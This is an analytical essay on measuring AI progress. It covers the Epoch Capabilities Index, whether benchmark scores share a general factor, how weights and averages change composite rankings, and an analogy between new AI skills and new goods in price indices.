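The high correlations led Epoch AI to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the equation behind it:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

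Here $C_m$, the capability of model $m$, is a fitted score rather than an amount of compute. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. The function $\sigma$ keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

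In the paper's units, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the equation gives GPT-4o a score of $\sigma(3 \times (-0.23))$, or 33%, and GPT-5 a score of $\sigma(3 \times 0.65)$, or 88%. With a slope of 6, the scores would be 20% and 98%.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

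The fitted equation can also predict missing scores. In cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, but some of that variation is easy to predict because any model will do better on an easy benchmark than on a hard one. Within single benchmarks, the fit accounted for an average of 71% of the variation when there were more than 25 scores, and 81% when there were more than 40.

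### A second component called "Claudiness"

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for common abilities without assuming that there is only one. If models are plotted by their mathematics and coding scores and the points lie close to a line, a model's position along the line nearly determines both scores. This position is the first principal component. The second is how far the model lies to one side or the other of the line, which separates models unusually good at mathematics from those unusually good at coding. With more benchmarks, each component is a weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

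Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the ECI. The first component explains about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive and fairly similar. The second is only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. These benchmarks have the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
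|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

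The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their equation's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at locating photographs. The two analyses use nearly the same data, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

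Epoch AI filled gaps in the table using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more one-dimensional than they are, since models that are similar overall may still differ on the test with the missing score.

### Models with several capabilities

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed benchmark scores for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpret the three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

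Within a family, each capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For model $m$ in family $f$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where $C_m$ is now training compute, $S_m$ is the model's list of capabilities, $\theta_f$ gives their rates of improvement and $\nu_f$ their starting levels. For general capability, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family.

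Ruan and colleagues describe model families as differing only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, but that efficiency can vary by capability because $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ contain a separate number for each one. Suppose that in two families, tenfold compute raises both general capability and programming by one unit. If the first family starts 0.5 units ahead on general capability and 0.3 units behind on programming, its compute-equivalent gain is 3.2x for general capability and 0.5x for programming. Observational scaling laws are therefore compatible with gains that differ between skills, as long as a few capabilities account for those skills.

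Researchers disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe model performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A comparison with random data supported five factors. Three mattered most in Kearns's preferred statistical model, and he interprets these as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps.

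Human scores are clearer evidence against a single dimension. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and score near chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can produce both patterns. A 2026 Bayesian version of the ECI, which includes human scores, therefore has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a one-axis version does. But only 6% of its table has data, and repeated fits settled on different axes until its developers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones, so the results don't establish that these four axes are the basic skills of AI.

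The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, defines 18 capabilities in advance instead of extracting skills from scores, and rates how much of each capability a question demands. A model's resulting profile can then be used to predict which questions it will answer correctly. On kinds of task not used to fit the predictor, if a model gets one question right and another wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The team considers its method more predictive than the ECI, but these figures don't establish that, because ADeLe predicts results on single questions and the ECI predicts average scores.

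### Models from different years

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI points out that its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each model's score what a straight-line trend would predict for its release date. He also looked at shorter periods separately. His data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science.

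| Models | Number | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All, with original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, after subtracting the time trend | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong common factor remains among models of similar age. The share was 64% for the four models from after September 2024, but four models and four tests are too little data to conclude anything. None of the second components that Krakauer could test was statistically significant.

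Krakauer attributes the fall in the first component's share of variation, from 92% to 77%, to specialisation by AI companies. The groups of models are tiny, and a simpler explanation is that the later models could have differed less in overall ability. Suppose a common ability accounts for 90% of the variation in each of five scores, so that the first component explains 92% of the total. If the next group of models is only half as spread out in that ability but has the same specific strengths, the first component explains 75%, even though no company has specialised more. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the later models probably had less room to differ.

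He also reads too much into what remains after removing the common factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, and the average correlation is −0.24, which he takes as evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But with five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, removing the first component makes each model's remaining scores sum to about zero, so the average correlation must be close to −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists. The individual correlations may still be informative, since competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with science questions, and school mathematics with programming.

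Model size has a similar effect to age. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average rank correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size, but his results support a weaker claim, because much of the correlation remains and size accounts for only about half of the variation in the factor. Some of the remaining variation could reflect the amount of training text.

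### Techniques that arrive together

Models' scores can share a common factor even if no single technique improves every skill. Suppose a company discovers two techniques every year. One improves mathematics as much as 10x more compute would but does nothing for coding, and the other does the reverse. If each year's model adds both, it gains 10x on both skills, and the two scores rise together. Principal component analysis of the scores would find one dimension, even though neither technique has the same multiplier for both skills.

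Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a model that improves at one task improves at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers work on many at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat better evidence, though such data might also improve other skills.

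The difference matters for forecasts because, in the contingent world, a skill that developers stop working on would fall behind the index. One test would be to check whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark that nobody had trained for. Epoch AI notes that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

The choice of models can also completely hide a technique's effect. The ADeLe Team points out that a capability that all or none of the models in a sample have explains none of the differences between them. For example, if every model uses chain of thought, analyzing their scores cannot reveal how much it adds to each skill.

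### Predicting scores and estimating gains

The common factor is still useful for prediction. Ho and colleagues used it to predict time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The capability scores, which were calculated without time-horizon data, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks that had enough data.

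A model's scores on a range of tests also predict its score on a new test better than its size does. Kearns hid one of his 19 tasks at a time, fitted a prediction to the lower-scoring 80% of models and tested it on the rest. Predictions from five principal components had an average squared error of 1.47 on his transformed scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. His own factor model reached 1.16, but the difference from the components was not statistically significant. The components' error on individual tasks ranged from 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins to 10.1 for working out when someone could have been free.

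The index poorly predicts which of two models with nearly equal capability will be better at a particular skill. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other. OpenAI's o3 had a capability of 2.51 and its o4-mini 2.47. That difference would put o3 about 3 percentage points ahead on a benchmark with a slope of 3 and scores near 50%. If the prediction for each model is typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, o4-mini would score higher on about 40% of such benchmarks.

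A 10-point gap between predicted and actual scores can correspond to very different multiples of training compute, depending on the benchmark's slope. In the Llama families that Ho and colleagues used, a tenfold increase in training compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average. If the equation predicts 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 3 and the model scores 60%, the extra 10 points are equivalent to about 2.2 times the training compute. With a slope of 1, they would be equivalent to about 11 times. Even with a slope of 3, if a model scores 10 points above its prediction on one benchmark and 10 points below on another, its compute-equivalent gains on the two differ about fivefold. That is more than the fourfold difference that Epoch AI measured between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond.

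## Choosing weights for a single index of many skills

Even when one general factor predicts most of a model's scores, its compute-equivalent gains can differ several-fold from skill to skill. Anyone combining these gains into one number must choose a weight for each skill and a type of average. Either choice can change which of two techniques scores higher.

### Two techniques, five averages

Suppose technique X is worth 100x training compute on mathematics and 1x on recall, while technique Y is worth 8x on both. A weighted geometric mean raises each gain to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If mathematics has weight $w$ and recall has the rest,

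$$G = g_{\text{mathematics}}^{\,w} \times g_{\text{recall}}^{\,1-w}$$

Suppose an index takes the weighted geometric mean of the effective-compute gains on two skills, one of which is mathematics. Technique X gives a 100x gain on mathematics and no gain on the other skill, while technique Y gives 8x on both. Y scores 8x whatever the weights, but X's score depends on the weight $w$ given to mathematics. X scores 10x with equal weights, which puts it ahead of Y, but only 6.3x with 40% on mathematics, which puts it behind. The two are level when $100^w = 8$, at a weight of about 45%.

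Other averages disagree far more, even with equal weights:

| Rule | X | Y | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 10x | 8x | The average number of doublings of compute |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.5x | 8x | The baseline compute needed to match the technique, with a separate model for each skill |
| Harmonic mean | 2.0x | 8x | The compute saved in matching the baseline, with a separate model for each skill |
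| Minimum | 1x | 8x | The largest single baseline model that the technique equals or beats on both skills |
| Maximum | 100x | 8x | The smallest single baseline model that equals or beats the technique on both skills |

The geometric mean is the hardest of these to relate to total compute use. If a developer uses equal amounts of compute for a mathematics model and a recall model, X would save 49.5% of the total and Y would save 87.5%, yet the equal-weight geometric mean ranks X first.

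If X reached a mathematics score that the baseline never reaches, its gain on mathematics would be unbounded, and its geometric and arithmetic means would both be infinite, even with only 1% of the weight on mathematics. Large finite gains can also dominate the index. On the earlier example curve with a ceiling of 0.80, a score of 0.79 is worth 153x and a score of 0.7999 is worth about 31,000x. If mathematics and recall have equal weights and the gain on recall is 1x, this increase of about one percentage point on one test raises the geometric mean from 12x to 176x. Capping the largest gain would prevent this, but the index would then depend on the cap. A limit of 1,000x gives 32x, and a limit of 10,000x gives 100x.

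Another option is to average the scores first and then convert the average into compute. This usually gives a finite answer, but it hides cases where the baseline cannot match a new method on one skill with any amount of compute. Suppose the baseline scores 0.40 on both mathematics and recall with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and its two curves are equally steep but level off at 0.80 for mathematics and 1.0 for recall. A new method with the same compute scores 0.85 on mathematics and 0.40 on recall, for an average of 0.625. The baseline reaches that average with about 3.4 times the compute, by scoring 0.59 on mathematics and 0.66 on recall. The calculated gain is therefore 3.4x, even though no baseline model could match the new method at mathematics.

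### Where the weights come from

Even equal weights require a judgement, because they depend on what one counts. If an index contains three mathematics tests and one recall test, equal weight per test gives mathematics 75%, and X comes to 32x instead of 10x. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, deals with this by dividing the weight among categories first. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The index then depends on which categories the company chooses. Skill in languages other than English, for example, gets no weight because the company measures it separately.

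Weights based on the economic value of each kind of work suit questions about the economy. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets the weights with a statistical fit, so the benchmarks most informative about general capability count most. This removes much of the personal judgement, but it doesn't weight benchmarks by importance. A test whose results don't match the others tends to get a shallow slope in the fit, and therefore little influence, even if it measures the one skill a user needs. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. It also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 overall.

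Finally, the weights can be based on what the user needs a model for. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) lets users request their own sets of weights, each producing its own ranking of the models, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes combining results according to end users' preferences. I think this is the most defensible source of weights for anyone choosing a model, though it does not produce a single public number. A publisher who doesn't know what readers want could at least report the weights at which the ranking changes. For example, "X is ahead if mathematics counts for more than 45%" is more informative than "10x against 8x".

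Publishing the weights also lets developers see where extra training will most raise their index score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses deliberate training on a benchmark's datasets as a way to manipulate the ranking, similar to manipulating an election.

### What the theorems assume

In *How not to lie with statistics*, a well-known 1986 article on comparing computers, Fleming and Wallace argued for using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean to average normalised results (results divided by those of a reference machine). The arithmetic mean can also mislead when comparing training compute. Suppose method P needs 1 unit of compute to reach a target in mathematics and 10 units to reach one in recall, while method Q needs 10 and 1. P's gains over Q are 10x and 0.1x, with an arithmetic mean of 5.05x. Q's gains over P are 0.1x and 10x, with the same mean, so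 each method appears to be about five times as efficient as the other. The geometric mean is 1x in both directions.

This works because, on each skill, P's gain over Q is the reciprocal of Q's gain over P. Compute-equivalent gains have that property only if the multiplier doesn't change with scale. The rough figures for transformers and LSTMs are 14x in one direction and 37x in the other, so they don't have it. The argument also requires every gain to be finite and greater than zero, and it doesn't determine the weights.

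A second group of results treats benchmarks as elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, cast the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. A cardinal benchmark averages the scores, while an ordinal one uses only each task's ranking of the models. For ordinal benchmarks, they adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. No such benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

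- No single task always decides the order of every pair of models.
- If every task puts one model above another, the benchmark does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models are in the comparison.
- The benchmark accepts every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

The third condition is the one that usually fails in practice. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models, and the benchmark counts how often each model beats another. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model then enters, without changing how any task orders the original three. Model 2 beats the newcomer on all nine tasks and model 1 on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16.)

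The theorem does not apply to a weighted geometric mean of gains, because the mean uses the sizes of the gains. Using this mean requires assuming that a tenfold gain in mathematics and a tenfold gain in recall are comparable quantities. Compute gives them a common unit, but choosing the weights still requires deciding whether they matter equally.

The fourth condition is also stronger than it sounds. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by accuracy, speed and brevity on MMLU's 57 subjects, then combines the rankings by majority vote. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so majority voting gave no consistent order. A search through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But majority voting does give a consistent order when the rankings are single-peaked,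 meaning that the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 41% of the combinations of models and measures tested, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. Speed and accuracy conflict more than two reasoning skills would, so cycles should be rarer among skills alone.

Cardinal benchmarks have a weakness similar to the one Arrow's theorem describes, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on mathematics and trails by 8 on recall, so A has the higher average. If someone replaces half of the mathematics answer key with random answers, A's lead in mathematics shrinks to about 5 points, which has the same effect as halving the weight of mathematics. B now has the higher average, even though A still leads in mathematics and the stated weights haven't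 changed.

Zhang and Hardt calculated how far changes of this kind could move the rankings on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was. This is expected, because reweighting can't change the order when every task gives the same one. The pattern is an empirical result from 18 benchmarks, not a theorem. Zhang and Hardt also measured sensitivity by searching for the most damaging change, so everyday rankings will be steadier than their results suggest. People most want an index that covers many different skills, but the order in such an index depends most on its weights.

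### GPT-6 Astra on successive versions of an index

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how quickly a choice of tests can change a model's standing. Artificial Analysis was using version 4.1.1 of its index when Astra launched, and the launch summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes Astra as performing similarly to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 4 September, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol and second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4.3, days later, it was 6 points ahead of Sol and tied for first with Fable 5.1 at 53.

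Version 4.2 added long office projects (AA-Briefcase) and questions about professional documents (GDP.pdf). It dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and doubled the weight on private test material to 40%. Version 4.3 switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a set of business workflows. These two changes affected only 15% of the weight, but they coincided with Astra's move from second place to a tie.

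Artificial Analysis said it had been planning the changes for months and had delayed them to keep the index stable during major launches. I see no reason to doubt this. But comparing scores across versions would be badly misleading, because Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and 51 on version 4.3.

Multiplying each difference between Astra and Sol by the weight of its test gives a rough breakdown of the six-point lead:

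| Component of version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol (percentage points) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination (AA-Omniscience) | 5% | 41 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy (AA-Omniscience) | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

About two-thirds of the lead comes from the first two rows. The largest contribution comes from Astra making up answers less often, which is valuable but not obviously the kind of ability effective compute is meant to track. Two other components use Elo ratings, which are based on comparing models' work in pairs. Astra gained about 90 points on AA-Briefcase and lost about 45 on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. If version 4.3 converted both ratings the way version 5.0.1 converts AA-Briefcase, with 2,000 Elo points covering the full range, AA-Briefcase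 adds 0.7 and GDPval-AA subtracts 0.2.

On the same assumption, Sol would tie Astra only if GDPval-AA had about three-quarters of the total weight, so Astra's lead over Sol on these tests is fairly robust. Astra's tie with Fable 5.1 is not robust, because Astra is 7 points better on Terminal-Bench. If the two were exactly level before rounding, doubling that test's weight would put Astra about 0.8 points ahead, and removing the test would put Fable 5.1 ahead by the same amount. By version 5.0.1, the index no longer included GDPval-AA, the test on which Astra had fallen behind its predecessor.

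### Whether equal steps on an index mean equal progress

According to one critique of AI measurement, graphs of progress would lack a good vertical axis even if everyone agreed on the weights, because nobody knows how to make each unit represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a rise from 40% to 60% is not necessarily twice as large an improvement as a rise from 60% to 70%.

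Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the size of the steps comes from the S-shaped logistic curve in the ECI's equation. Take three successive models that score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark, and convert the scores into capability with three different S-shaped curves:

| Assumed curve | Step from 50% to 88% | Step from 88% to 98% | Apparent trend |
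|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 1.9 | Steady |
| Normal | 1.2 | 0.9 | Slowing |
| Cauchy (much longer tails) | 2.5 | 13.4 | Accelerating |

The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice. With many overlapping benchmarks, leading models rarely score close to 100% on all of them, so switching to a realistic alternative curve would change the details more than the broad trend. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

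Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The same progress could therefore appear as a straight line on a graph of the ECI and as exponential growth on a graph of the time horizon, and neither graph shows how much more capable the models have become.

This objection does not apply to a compute-equivalent gain on a single test. Squaring every score would change the baseline's curve and the new model's score together, so the equivalent compute would stay the same. An average of gains is therefore independent of the scoring scale, unlike an average of scores, but it breaks down at a ceiling where an average of scores would not.

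The critique's other argument is about which tests enter an index. Benchmark designers replace tests that models have saturated with ones that separate current models. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index removed three widely used tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Many new benchmarks since 2024 have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose reasoning improves by 2 units a year and factual knowledge by 0.5. An index that weights them equally rises by 1.25 units a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 1.7 units a year, or 36% faster, even though both skills are improving at the same rates as before.

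The ECI did start rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI responds to the worry about composition by noting that METR's time horizons and an index built only from mathematics benchmarks show the same change of pace. But these measures may have the same flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it would normally be. The mathematics index consists mostly of newer and harder tests. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and progress seems to quicken at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because small differences in the reliability of each step multiply. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that did not change in this way, showed no acceleration.

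That last result supports the critique, though it is only one benchmark. A real acceleration caused by reasoning training would also show up most strongly in mathematics and long tasks, so the pattern fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tests, with fixed weights and a wide enough range of difficulty that neither the oldest nor the newest models score near 0% or 100%.

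## New goods in price indices as a guide to new abilities

A price index compares what the same goods cost at two dates, so a new product can cause a problem because it has no earlier price. Similarly, one unbounded gain in AI capability can make an average of gains infinite. Economists can still put a finite value on a new product, but they need information that is hard to get for AI skills.

### A product with no earlier price

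The two classic price indices use different baskets of goods. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the quantities people bought at the earlier date ($q_0$), and the Paasche index the cost of those they bought at the later date ($q_t$):

$$P_L = \frac{\sum p_t q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0}, \qquad P_P = \frac{\sum p_t q_t}{\sum p_0 q_t}$$

Suppose bread rises from \$2 to \$3 a loaf while milk stays at \$1 a litre. A household used to buy 10 loaves and 5 litres, and now buys 8 loaves and 6 litres. The Laspeyres index is 35/25, or 1.40, and the Paasche index is 30/22, or 1.36.

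If the household also starts buying two jars of a new spread at \$3 each, the Laspeyres index stays at 1.40, because the old basket contains no spread. Calculating the Paasche index requires the spread's earlier price, which doesn't exist.

Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the usual solution to a 1940 article by John Hicks. He filled in the missing price with what economists now call the reservation price, the lowest price at which people would have bought none of the good. A good that is too expensive for someone to buy any of it is, for that person, the same as one that doesn't exist. If the spread's reservation price is \$10, the Paasche index is 36/42, or about 0.86, so the household's cost of living has fallen even though bread has become more expensive. If the reservation price is infinite, the index is zero, as if everything had become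 free.

### Light, breakfast cereal and the cost of living

The problem doesn't arise when a new product provides an old service. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, studied lighting for this reason. Candles and electric bulbs are different goods, but both produce light, so he could estimate how efficiently each technology produced it and calculate the price of light itself back to Babylonian times. He found that traditional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, or nearly 4% a year.

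Nordhaus expressed the price of a fixed amount of light in hours of work, according to Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019). A compute-equivalent gain on one skill works in the same way, since the score stays fixed and only the compute needed to reach it changes. But a price index for light leaves out everything else that electricity made possible, such as television, which no number of candles could power.

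Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated the reservation price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. Using 137 weeks of supermarket sales from seven US metropolitan areas, he estimated how each brand's sales responded to its own price and to competitors' prices. He then extended the new cereal's demand curve up to the reservation price, where sales would be zero, which was \$7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of \$3.48. The cereal was worth about \$78 million a year to consumers beyond what they paid for it, or 31 cents a person.

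Prices in the data never came close to \$7, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve at prices where there were no sales. For a more cautious estimate, Hausman drew a straight line from the average price, using the curve's slope at that point, which gave a reservation price of \$5.55 to \$5.94.

He also made a rough estimate for cereal as a whole. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of consumption. If their reservation prices were all about twice their actual prices, the official price index for cereal would be about 25% too high. He lowered this to 20% because a new brand lets its maker charge more for its existing ones. Both figures extrapolate from a single, unusually successful brand. Companies had already withdrawn more than 95 of the roughly 190 cereals they launched between 1980 and 1992.

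In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan objected to the way it separates supply from demand. To learn how buyers respond to price, a researcher needs price changes that are unrelated to changes in demand. Hausman used prices in other cities to find them, assuming that cities share changes in cost but not changes in demand. A national advertising campaign would break that assumption if it raised demand everywhere, and the manufacturer might raise prices everywhere at the same time. Sales would then hold up despite the higher prices, so buyers would appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated value of the new cereal would probably be too high. The size of the error depends on how much national demand changed.

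The Boskin Commission's report to the Senate Finance Committee, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), estimated that the US consumer price index overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points. About 0.6 points of this came from new products and changes in quality. According to *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, part of the problem is that statisticians often add new products late and miss the price falls that tend to follow a launch. After some improvements to the index, former members of the commission put the remaining error at 0.73 to 0.9 points.

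The New York Review of Books reported that some other economists thought the government's statisticians might already be overestimating improvements in quality, by at least as much as the commission thought they were underestimating them.

### A finite gain from an infinite price

Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, showed how to include new goods without estimating a reservation price. The method assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one good becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers reduce the quantity they buy of it, relative to the other, by about $\sigma$%. The correction multiplies $P_C$, the price index of goods sold at both dates:

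$$P = P_C \times \left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\lambda_{t-1}}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share of spending at the later date that goes to goods sold at both dates, and $\lambda_{t-1}$ is the same share at the earlier date. Spending on new goods lowers $\lambda_t$, and earlier spending on goods that have since disappeared lowers $\lambda_{t-1}$.

The spending share measures how much buyers want the new goods, and $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers could substitute other goods for them. If new goods take 10% of spending and none disappear, the ratio is 0.9. With $\sigma = 5$, the factor is $0.9^{1/4}$, or 0.974, so the index falls a further 2.6%. With $\sigma = 2$, it falls a further 10%, and with $\sigma = 1.1$, a further 65%. The gain grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches 1. With $\sigma = 1.01$, buyers would need about 38,000 times their budget to be equally well off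 without the new goods.

With a constant elasticity, the reservation price is infinite, because people would buy a little of the good at any price. The gain can still be finite. Diewert and Feenstra demonstrate this for a single new good whose demand curve is $q = k p^{-\sigma}$. The gain is the area under the curve from the actual price $p_t$ upwards, as a share of total spending $E$:

$$\frac{1}{E} \int_{p_t}^{\infty} k p^{-\sigma}\, dp = \frac{s}{\sigma - 1}, \qquad \sigma > 1$$

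Here $s$ is the new good's share of spending. With $\sigma = 2$, doubling the price cuts the quantity to a quarter, and the area under the curve is finite. With $\sigma = 1$, doubling the price only halves the quantity, so people spend the same amount however high the price goes, and the area is infinite.

Much of the gain under a constant-elasticity demand curve comes from prices that nobody has ever paid. Diewert and Feenstra calculate the gain from a straight-line demand curve, the kind Hausman used for his cautious estimate, and get $s/(2\sigma)$. If the new good takes 10% of spending and $\sigma = 2$, the gain is 2.5% with the straight line and 10% with the constant-elasticity curve. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the straight-line gain rises only to 5%, while the constant-elasticity gain grows without limit. That unlimited growth comes entirely from the part of the curve beyond the straight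 line, where there are usually no sales to observe.

Diewert and Feenstra also tested the correction on sales of 19 varieties of frozen orange juice in one Chicago-area store. The constant-elasticity method gave a gain about six times as large as a more flexible demand model with finite reservation prices did. Hausman found that assuming a constant elasticity would have roughly tripled his estimate for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. That assumption treats all cereals as equally good substitutes, although another kind of Cheerios is a much closer substitute for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios than Shredded Wheat is.

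### Skills in place of goods

Feenstra's result suggests that an unbounded gain on one skill need not make a method's overall gain infinite. This is an argument by analogy, with skills in place of goods and training compute in place of money. The price of a skill is the amount of compute needed to produce a unit of it, and a skill that the baseline can never reach has an infinite price in baseline compute. The overall gain is the factor by which a user's budget of baseline compute would have to grow to make that user as well off as with the new method. If users substitute between skills with a constant elasticity $\sigma$, the gain is

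$$G = \left(\sum_k w_k \, g_k^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $g_k$ is the gain on skill $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of compute the user would spend on that skill with the new method.

This formula gives the arithmetic mean when $\sigma$ is 0, the geometric mean as $\sigma$ approaches 1, and the harmonic mean when $\sigma$ is 2. Interpreted this way, a geometric mean implies an elasticity of exactly 1, the highest value at which a single unbounded gain makes the total infinite.

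When $\sigma$ is greater than 1, an unbounded gain adds nothing to the sum, and the total stays finite. The earlier technique gave a gain of 100x on mathematics and 1x on recall. With equal shares and $\sigma = 2$, its total gain is 1.98x, and making the gain on mathematics unbounded would raise the total only to 2x.

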